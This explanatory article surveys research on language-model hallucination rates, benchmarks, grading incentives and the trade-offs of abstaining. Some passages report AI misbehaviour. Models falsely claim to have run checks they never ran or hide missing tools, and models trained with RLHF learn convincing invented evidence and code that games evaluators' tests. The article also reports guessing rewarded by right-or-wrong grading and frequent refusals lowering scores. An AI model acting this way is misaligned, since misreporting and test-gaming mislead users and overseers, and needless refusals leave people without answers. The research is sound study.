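Error rates have also varied widely between generations of other developers' models. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, answered 29% of the questions correctly and 64% wrongly. Its successor, GLM-5, answered 27% correctly and only 25% wrongly, because its conditional rate fell from 90% to 34%. Models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, changed much less. From V3, released in December 2024, to V3.2, accuracy rose from 25% to 33% and the overall error rate fell from 67% to 54%. xAI's Grok 4 was 13 percentage points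 more accurate than Grok 3, and its conditional rate was 64%, down from 85%. A later model, Grok 4.20, had the lowest conditional rate on the leaderboard in April 2026, at 17%.

### How far to trust small differences

Scores in these series depend on the grader as well as the models. Fable 5 had a net score of 40 in June and 43 on Artificial Analysis's August leaderboard, although nobody had announced a new version. In between, Artificial Analysis had replaced the model that grades the answers, and had said that scores would go up slightly because the new grader was more robust. A 3-point gain between a model tested in the spring and one tested in the autumn could therefore come entirely from the grader.

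The same caution applies to the older figures. Gemini 3 Pro's conditional rate was 88% at its launch and 91% on the leaderboard four months later. GPT-5's accuracy went from 39% to 41% over about the same period. Differences of 2 or 3 points between neighbouring models in the tables therefore mean little, but the changes from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro are far too large to result from the grading.

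Developers might also have trained their models on the test. Artificial Analysis published a tenth of the original questions, and training on those would raise a model's score without improving its general knowledge. Such a model should do better on the published questions than on the private ones. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 in October 2026, it compared the two for 86 models and reported that net scores were on average 0.2 points lower on the published questions. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.991. So training on the published questions doesn't explain the rise in accuracy.

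### The newest models

The published scores for the latest models from Google and Anthropic are on version 1.1, which has harder questions. These models' error rates therefore can't be added to the tables, but they show the direction of change.

Fable 5.2's overall error rate on version 1.1 is about 12%, half of Fable 5.1's on the original, and its accuracy is 12 points higher. Version 1.1 has harder questions, so Fable 5.2 has almost certainly improved by more than these figures suggest. When it doesn't get a question right, it still guesses wrongly more than half the time rather than declining to answer, so it makes fewer errors than its predecessors mostly because it gets more questions right.

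Google continued in the direction it took with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have conditional rates of 4% and 11% at high reasoning, down from 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the old questions. Removing easy questions barely changes this rate, and the questions that Artificial Analysis added could hardly explain so large a fall.

As of late 2026, two leading developers have reached low error rates in different ways. Anthropic's model answers most questions and is usually right, while Google's leaves many more unanswered. Both companies can truthfully advertise fewer errors than before, but a person who switches from one model to the other will get a very different mix of right answers, wrong answers and replies of "I don't know".

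### Ordinary conversations

Few people ask a chatbot obscure questions such as the heating value of coal coke, so developers also test their models on the kinds of prompts users send. OpenAI has published the most figures from such tests. It has changed the prompts, the models it compares and the unit it counts, so the sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

At the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI reported that the version that answers without extended reasoning made incorrect claims 9.6% of the time, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, a reduction of 26%. The share of responses with at least one major factual error fell by 44%. The 9.6% is a share of claims, though *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025), a news report on the launch, took it to mean that roughly one in ten of GPT-5's responses could contain a hallucination.

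The next comparison covers three reasoning models. Aigazine, an AI news site, gives these figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, which come from thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

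Aigazine describes the improvement as roughly 30 to 40%. The share of responses with a major error was 34% lower for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1, but only 21% lower than for GPT-5, because GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5.

Of the three models, GPT-5.1 made the most errors in ordinary conversations but by far the fewest on AA-Omniscience. GPT-5.2 made the fewest errors in conversation, yet it gave many more wrong answers than GPT-5.1 on the hard questions in AA-Omniscience. So a drop in errors on hard questions does not guarantee a drop in the errors most users see. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-5.1 did well on AA-Omniscience by abstaining when it didn't know the answer, and everyday prompts offer fewer occasions for that.

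OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, as it had GPT-5.5, on conversations in which users had flagged errors. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports whether the new response contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged error. The gap was widest at the fastest settings, which use the least reasoning. This matters for ordinary users because they often get quick answers, while the leaderboard figures above mostly come from slow and expensive settings.

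OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucinations, so the error rates should be much higher than those in normal use. The first of the two measures is more informative about new errors.

The system card includes a simpler test of whether a model reports what it couldn't do. OpenAI gave each model a task that would normally need a web search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the final message failed to mention the problem. At maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. In coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports about the work, such as claiming to have run a check that was never run, Sol's rate was four times Astra's. Users may find such statements about a model's own actions harder to check than a date or a name.

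### A hallucination rate that changed overnight

The most widely visible figure for Astra is its 4.2% score on an "internal hallucination benchmark" in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.2%. Readers could easily mistake the 4.2% for the share of Astra's answers that are false.

The benchmark probably measures how often a model misrepresents its own capabilities, for example by claiming that it can send an email when it can't. OpenAI lists it under alignment, next to tests of whether models get around restrictions. According to the same announcement, Astra made fewer misleading claims about its own capabilities in a "capability-hallucination evaluation", and in one evaluation was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent them. The benchmark's scores, 12.2 and 4.2, also differ by a factor of about three, so this is most likely the same test. If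 so, the scores don't show how often Astra is wrong about history or medicine.

The numbers also changed after publication. Using archived copies of the page, Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the first version gave rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. About three hours later, the rates were 2% and 9.4%, and by the next evening they had returned to the original figures. Sol's rate was roughly three times Astra's in the original version and nearly five times Astra's in the changed one.

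OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. That is reasonable, but a change of 2 points is half of a 4% rate. As hallucination rates fall, such variation matters more when comparing one generation with the next. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gives hardly any details of this test and omits the number of items, so nobody outside the company can work out how much of the difference is chance.

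### Long conversations with sources

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) designed *HalluHard* to be closer to professional work. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, and each conversation continues with follow-up questions. Models must cite a source for their factual claims. A grading system then fetches the cited material and judges whether it exists and supports the claim.

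Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest hallucination rate in the original paper, at about 30%. Without search, its rate was roughly twice as high. Even with search, models often cited a real source for something that wasn't in it. A lawyer who confirmed only that a cited case existed would miss these errors.

These rates are much higher than OpenAI's figures for everyday prompts from the same winter, and the tests differ in almost every important way. The *HalluHard* questions are deliberately hard. Even a true claim fails if the cited source doesn't support it. In long conversations, an early mistake can also carry over into later answers, which single-question tests don't measure.

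### Summaries of a document

Vectara's summarisation test covers more models but shows less change. On its original set of about a thousand short documents, GPT-4 had a hallucination rate of 1.8%, GPT-4 Turbo 1.69%, GPT-4o 1.49% and GPT-5 1.4%, according to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*. The rate fell slightly with each of these four models, but GPT-5 did slightly worse than the earlier GPT-4.5 preview.

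The differences are too small to support the headline. The test used about a thousand documents, so the gap of 0.09 percentage points between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is one summary, and the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is only about four summaries. If a model's true rate is 1.5%, chance would commonly move its measured rate by about 0.4 points in either direction. At most, these figures show that models were already good at summarising short news stories by GPT-4 and had little room to improve.

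Over the same period, models learned far more facts. GPT-5 answered twice as many AA-Omniscience questions correctly as the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model summarising a short article needs little of that knowledge, because the article contains everything it should write. Vectara's newer, harder set makes it easier to see whether later models have improved.

### Knowledge, guessing and everyday errors

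Across these tests, models' knowledge has grown fairly steadily. On AA-Omniscience, OpenAI's best accuracy tripled from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to Astra. Accuracy fell with some releases, including GPT-5.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and GLM-5, but only by a few points each time, and the next OpenAI and Anthropic models more than made up for the drops.

Models' tendency to guess has followed no such trend. OpenAI's conditional rate went from 38% to 87%, down to 51%, up to 92% and down to 51% again in less than two years. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 differed so much in how readily they abstained that experience with the first was a poor guide to the second. Google's rate rose to 91% before falling sharply, and Anthropic's mostly rose from Claude 4 Sonnet to Fable 5.1. A newer version number is therefore decent evidence that a model will answer more questions correctly, but very weak evidence that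 it will abstain when it can't.

On the hard questions in the original AA-Omniscience, more than half of the answers from the leading OpenAI and Google models of mid-2025 were wrong. By September 2026, about a quarter of the leading models' answers were wrong. On OpenAI's everyday prompts, only about one in seventeen GPT-5.2 responses had a major error by December 2025. A person who asks ordinary questions can now go a long time between errors, then ask a hard question in the same chat and face a several times higher chance of a wrong answer.

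## Why models learn more facts but do not always guess less

A model's overall error rate equals (1 − accuracy) × its conditional hallucination rate. The error rate therefore depends on both how much the model knows and how often it guesses when it doesn't know. A model with 40% accuracy and an 80% conditional rate answers 48% of all questions wrongly. Raising its accuracy to 60% would lower that to 32%, while halving its conditional rate instead would lower it to 24%.

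Developers can raise accuracy fairly dependably by building larger models, but the conditional rate depends more on how they train those models and what they reward.

### How much a model can remember

A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, which have limited capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates of 2 to 3.6 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits, so storing it requires several parameters even under ideal conditions. Better training methods can't shrink it much further, because the model can't work out the year from other facts it knows.

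Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The hardest include naming the research field of a computer scientist whose work has only 10 to 50 citations. Across 93 models with publicly released parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. Between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by about 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In reasoning, a new model can match one twice its size from about three and a half months earlier. If factual recall had improved as quickly, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

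Part of the close fit between scores and model size comes from how Li built the test. Li sorted the questions by which of six increasingly capable models could answer them, and dropped any that a weaker model got right but a stronger one got wrong. This method favours a smooth rise with size, but it seems less likely to hide an improvement over time.

Size is only half of it, because models also need to see a fact often enough to learn it. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues showed that a model's accuracy on a question was strongly correlated with the number of training documents that mention the person or thing it asks about. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined the two factors. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, then scored each reference from 0 to 1 for whether it was real, correctly cited and relevant. For 16 of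 the models, the scores roughly followed this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in the training data. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With these coefficients, making a model ten times larger improves its references about as much as asking it about a topic with 1,600 times as many published works. Size and topic together explain about 60% of the variation in scores.

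Models therefore score much lower on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has only 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the second topic. The rounded coefficients they publish give a figure closer to 33 trillion, which is still twenty times the size of the largest model they tested. A railway bridge covered by only one local newspaper would be even harder.

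The study is observational, and nobody outside the developers can count how often a topic appears in most models' training data. It also measures only knowledge, because the prompt required ten references and allowed no comment, so the models had no proper way to abstain.

### Larger models do not reliably guess less

Jackson and colleagues found in November 2025 that larger models were generally more accurate on AA-Omniscience. The most accurate model at the test's launch was Grok 4, which Elon Musk had said has 3 trillion parameters. Net scores, which subtract wrong answers from right ones, were less closely related to size. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than larger versions of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, because it gave wrong answers to only 51% of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

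OpenAI suggests one reason why learning more facts does not make a model better at judging when to abstain. A small model that can't read Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model that can read some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Extra training can give a model partial knowledge where it had none, and questions it can partly answer are harder to decline.

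### Why true text still produces false statements

The most detailed account of guessing is *Why language models hallucinate*, which OpenAI released in September 2025. Adam Tauman Kalai, whose dissertation title the chatbot got wrong, wrote it with Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

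Kalai and colleagues start with basic training, in which a model learns to match the probabilities of the text it sees. Even if every statement in that text were true, the model could still generate falsehoods. To show how many, they compare generating statements with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid.

Half the statements in this judging task come from the same source as the training text, so they are all valid. The other half are errors picked evenly from all the plausible ones. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The main theorem is then:

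error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements, which is usually tiny compared with E. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of real text. Basic training tends to make δ small, because a model with a large gap could fit the text better by scaling its probabilities up or down.

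The judge can accept an error or reject a valid statement. If it accepts an error, the model has given that error a fairly high probability and will sometimes generate it. If it rejects valid statements, those statements still make up some share of real text, and a well-calibrated model gives about the same share of its probability to everything the judge rejects. The few valid statements in that group can receive only a little of this probability, so most of it goes to errors.

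Birthdays show how tight the bound can be. Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and a model always answers, spreading its guesses evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, which is set by the 364 wrong dates. The judge therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong half the time. By the theorem, the model must generate a wrong date at least 363 times in 364, and it actually does so 364 times in 365.

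The next step is to estimate how many such gaps a model has. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate after basic training should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, though not necessarily the same ones. The argument builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many items have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all.

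The full bound subtracts correction terms, which matter when there is little data. With a million training examples and 20% of facts seen once, the bound implies an error rate of at least about 8% for a perfectly calibrated model. With a billion examples, that minimum rises to about 19%.

Academic references fit this part of the theory poorly. Publications tend to be mentioned in several places, so few should appear only once in the training data, yet models are known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can also err because it represents some kinds of information badly, and that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is plausible, but it means counting facts that appear only once will not predict how often a model invents a citation.

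### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers train models further after this stage, partly to reduce false statements, and they use test scores to decide which methods and versions to keep. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right still scores higher on average than "I don't know".

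OpenAI looked at ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that does not help solve the problem scores 3 or 4, while a fair one containing factual errors or hallucinations can score 5 or 6. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that human raters, whose preferences also shape training, often favour confident and fluent answers over hedged ones.

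On SimpleQA, OpenAI's small model o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, while the later gpt-5-thinking-mini, also small, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly. A leaderboard that ranked them by accuracy would put o4-mini first, even though it gave wrong answers nearly three times as often.

Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) if it answers. This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so t is the confidence above which answering scores better on average than abstaining.

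| Confidence needed (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 |

A confidence threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, so answering at 70% confidence would lose 0.2 points on average. The 2025 version of the paper mistakenly gives this penalty as 2, which would set the threshold at two-thirds. The same rule applies to users. A lawyer who thinks an invented case would hurt her nine times as much as a real one would help should want the model to answer only when its confidence is at least 90%.

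Telling models the penalty for a wrong answer changes how they behave, but not enough to stop them from guessing too often. In an experiment on SimpleQA with a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt explained the scoring. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four leading models in the experiment scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

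The experiment does not show that grading is the main reason models guess. Showing that would require evidence that developers rejected ways of reducing errors because those methods lowered accuracy scores. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed far less than the models before them, even though most tests still rewarded guessing. Developers can therefore resist the incentive, but GPT-5.2's return to guessing a month after GPT-5.1 suggests that they don't always do so.

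Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. A model could learn to abstain when a test states a penalty for wrong answers and still guess in ordinary conversation. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained also leaves no room for useful hedges such as "I would guess".

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several writers have argued that language models will always hallucinate, and Smith and colleagues still describe hallucination as an inherent limitation. OpenAI disagrees, pointing out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and said "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem about judging and generating does not rule out such a system, because its bound is uninformative when δ, which measures miscalibration, is large, and later training can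 increase δ.

The counterexample is sound, but the system it describes avoids errors by answering very few questions. OpenAI itself cites theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A general-purpose chatbot also has no list of the questions it can answer, so it has to estimate its chance of being right, and some of those estimates will be wrong.

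So a chatbot that is useful on any subject will probably always make some false statements, but these arguments don't determine how many. Gemini 4 Argon's conditional rate of 4% is far below the rates of most models a year earlier. OpenAI is right that greater accuracy alone will not eliminate hallucinations, because some questions are impossible to answer.

### What reasoning does to the error rate

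Writing out intermediate steps helps a model recall facts, even when a question doesn't require reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so each model had the same stored knowledge in both conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 21% of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly without reasoning and about 28% with it.

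Some of the gain came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose to 26%. Recalling related facts also helped. The model got the tenth king of Nepal wrong without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and reached the right name.

The facts a model recalls while reasoning can be false. On the same questions, 41% of final answers were correct when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Harder questions explain some of this difference, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

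The benefit of reasoning also varies from model to model. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning and found that accuracy was higher with reasoning in 18 of them. The average gain was 2.3 points, but the changes ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) raised a reasoning model's score on factual questions by about one point by telling it to "think step-by-step". The same instruction did not help with mathematics, which suggests that developers have trained models to reason better about mathematics than about the facts they have learned.

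Training models to reason can also make them guess more. Developers commonly teach reasoning by having a model attempt problems and rewarding it when its final answer is correct. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models this way on competition mathematics, then tested them on problems made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a number needed for the solution. After training, Llama 3.1 8B declined none of the 600 unanswerable word problems in one test set and only 1% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

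Replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding "I don't know" for those, raised the two rates to 79% and 70%. Accuracy on the four larger sets of answerable problems fell by at most 5 points for any model. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still declined almost none of the unanswerable mathematics problems. All the answerable test problems were mathematical, so the results don't show whether the models also began declining factual questions they could have answered.

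*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) likewise reports that rewarding only final answers leads models to make more false statements in their reasoning. This probably explains the jump in hallucinations with o3 and o4-mini. But Shi and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and OpenAI's models may respond differently to training.

### Training models to abstain, and what it costs

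It is hard to reward abstention without making a model abstain too often. In *KARL* (2026), a right-or-wrong reward improved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on factual questions but eliminated its abstentions. Adding a fixed reward for abstaining often had the opposite effect, and models soon abstained on every question. The training method compares a group of attempts at each question, and early in training many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstentions score highest in those groups, so the model learns to abstain before it learns to answer. According to *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for abstaining can reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

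A model that declines uncertain questions will decline some that it would have answered correctly. Suppose a model perfectly estimates its chance of being right on each of 100 questions. That chance is 95% on 40 of them, 60% on another 30, and 20% on the last 30.

| Answers only when | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 62 | 38 | 0 |
| More than 50% sure | 56 | 14 | 30 |
| More than 75% sure | 38 | 2 | 60 |

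Moving from the first row to the second loses 6 right answers but avoids 24 wrong ones. The next step loses 18 right answers and avoids only 12 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if wrong answers do a lot of harm. A model that is worse at judging how likely it is to be right would lose more right answers for each error it avoids.

Kalai and colleagues measured this downside on SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table gives shares of all 4,326 questions, and the shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

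| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

GPT-5 avoided about four wrong answers for every right one it lost, but Gemini 3 Pro avoided only about two.

Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on SimpleQA. When they didn't mention the scoring, it got 16% of the questions right and 21% wrong, and abstained on the rest. When they told it that only correct answers would count, it got 22% right and 77% wrong. Abstaining more often meant about 6 fewer right answers per hundred questions, but also about 56 fewer wrong ones.

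Training a model to abstain can have a similar effect. After the training described in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a model abstained on 55% of the questions in PopQA, a factual test. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22% to 40%, while its accuracy on all the questions fell by less than 15% in relative terms. It still gave wrong answers to about 27% of all the questions.

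Other papers report no loss in performance. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, say that their method improves abstention while fully preserving accuracy. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that teaching a model to refuse unanswerable questions does not hurt its performance on other tasks. The second result is less surprising, because a model loses no correct answers by refusing unanswerable questions. The same paper found that models can also avoid errors in long answers by including less information, which a reader may not notice.

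Caution can also make a model look less knowledgeable than it is. Li's questions carry no penalty for wrong answers. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% on them, Opus 4.7 67.6% and Opus 4.8 61.9%. Li attributes most of the decline to more frequent refusals, since a mild penalty for wrong answers largely restores the expected order. Still, a user who needed one of those answers didn't get it, whether the model had lost the fact or declined to state it.

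### What search can and cannot fix

Search lets a model answer more questions without being any larger. It should help most with rare facts, and Smith and colleagues recommend it for topics that models can't recall reliably. In the *HalluHard* tests, search roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate.

What a model does when a search finds nothing useful still depends on its training. OpenAI points out that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing then, just as it does without search. A model also has to know what to search for. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about MCP, which in context clearly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that takes it to mean "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing.

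Some errors don't come from missing facts. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, although there is only one. Models process text in chunks instead of single letters, which makes counting letters hard, and reading a web page probably wouldn't help. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and got the right answer.

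## Whether the errors that remain are harder to notice

Anyone can count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" by looking at the word, so a wrong count is easy to catch. If each new generation of models mostly stops making mistakes like this one but keeps making ones only a specialist would recognise, readers will be less likely to catch any given remaining error, even if they check as carefully as before.

Suppose a model makes 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, and a reader who checks everything catches 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. She misses 38 errors. The next model makes 10 obvious errors and 30 subtle ones, and she misses 25. Total errors have fallen by 60%, but the errors she misses have fallen by only 34%, and the share she catches has dropped from 62% to about 38%. She is still better off, because removing errors can't by itself increase the number she misses. That number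 would rise only if the new model made more subtle errors than the old one, worded its errors more convincingly, or led her to check less.

### What is left after the obvious mistakes

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise his paper about poetry workshops on environmental change. The summary included a finding that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study had not looked at memory, and Illingworth noticed the error only because he had written the paper. He points out that a figure such as 27% makes a sentence seem as if someone has checked it.

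In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, the models got nearly full marks on multiple-choice questions. Their remaining errors were concentrated in questions about changing scientific knowledge and questions that required updating a probability using new evidence. A patient would struggle to notice either kind of error, and a doctor might have to redo the probability calculation to find a mistake in it.

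Errors are also harder to find in long answers. Suppose a reader has time to check three claims, chosen at random. If an answer contains ten claims and one is false, she has a 30% chance of finding it. If a newer model writes thirty claims and one is false, its error rate per claim is two-thirds lower, but her chance of finding the error is 10%.

### When wrong answers replaced refusals

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 from the GPT (OpenAI), LLaMA (Meta) and BLOOM (an open scientific project) families. The tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and transforming information, such as rearranging an agenda. The researchers rated each question's difficulty by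 how often people expected an average person to fail. They sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals and text that didn't answer the question.

Larger models that had received further training, for example on human feedback, gave more correct answers. They also gave more incorrect ones, because avoidant responses became much rarer and almost disappeared with GPT-4. Many of the early models' avoidant responses were text that nobody could interpret as an answer, so plausible wrong answers had partly replaced failures that any user could see.

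The researchers also asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge whether models' outputs were correct. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions and to many of the anagrams, which are simple to verify. On the other tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that people accepted too many wrong answers for safe use at almost every level of difficulty. People could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject more of the answers to them. The main chart groups these mistakes by difficulty, not by model, so it does not show whether people accepted GPT-4's wrong answers more often than GPT-3's.

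Obvious mistakes may not be the first to disappear. In one result, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. A model that can add 50-digit numbers may still get 3913 plus 92 wrong. Anyone who checked that sum would catch the error, but few people would think to check it.

Zhou and colleagues did not test models that use tools or extended reasoning. In a separate note, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues described dozens of similar failures in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they picked the examples by hand, so the note can't show how common such failures were. Since then, some models, such as Gemini 4 Argon, have gone back to abstaining often, while others, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, still rarely abstain.

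### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human ratings, can reward errors that the raters miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder to catch.

The study used two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, were given the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements, and they did not know whether an output came from the model before or after the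 training.

The researchers ran the reading experiment twice, once with a training signal modelled on human judgements of arguments about the same kind of passage, and once with a signal modelled on ordinary users' preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators also tended to write simple tests.

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
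|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the models were trained, evaluators caught 35% and 30% of the wrong answers in the two reading experiments, fewer than they would have caught by tossing a coin. The models' accuracy had barely changed. The trained models would have had to make 33% to 38% fewer errors to keep the number of uncaught errors the same.

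The table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions don't explain the rise. A lack of effort by evaluators doesn't explain it either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests when checking the trained model's programs.

The model's errors changed after training. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its incorrect programs had usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training some passed all of the evaluator's tests. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full test set, while the earlier program, which the evaluator had easily identified as wrong, passed 58.3%.

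These models were far smaller than current chatbots, and three minutes is a short time to check a claim against a long passage. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained on whether their answers were actually correct were more accurate and misled people far less often. Companies can reward correctness directly in mathematics and much of programming, so models may be more misleading in subjects where training still depends on what raters find convincing.

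### Confident wording

Users can also look for signs of doubt in the wording of an answer. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, estimate the danger of confident wording with a simple product:

over-reliance risk = overconfidence rate × reliance rate

The overconfidence rate is the share of strongly worded answers, such as "I am 100% sure it is", that are wrong. The reliance rate is the share of strongly worded answers that people rely on instead of looking up the answer. Multiplying the two rates gives the risk. For GPT-4o, the overconfidence rate was 11.26% in English and 14.85% in Japanese, and the reliance rate was 66.34% in English and 78.91% in Japanese. The risk was therefore 7.47% in English and 11.72% in Japanese. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it was 25% in English and 55% in Japanese.

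The reliance figures come from bilingual participants who saw hard geography questions and only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's...". This isolates the effect of wording, since participants never saw an answer they could judge. The overconfidence rates came from a different set of questions, so the product of overconfidence and reliance is an estimate, not a count of mistakes people made. The estimate also treats reliance as fixed, although people may rely more on a model as it improves.

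Participants relied less on hedged answers than on confident ones. But models rarely hedge unless a prompt asks them to, and people relied even more on plain statements than on strongly worded ones. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded certain, and the two Llama models were no more accurate when they did. Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, but participants gave those hedges less weight than English ones.

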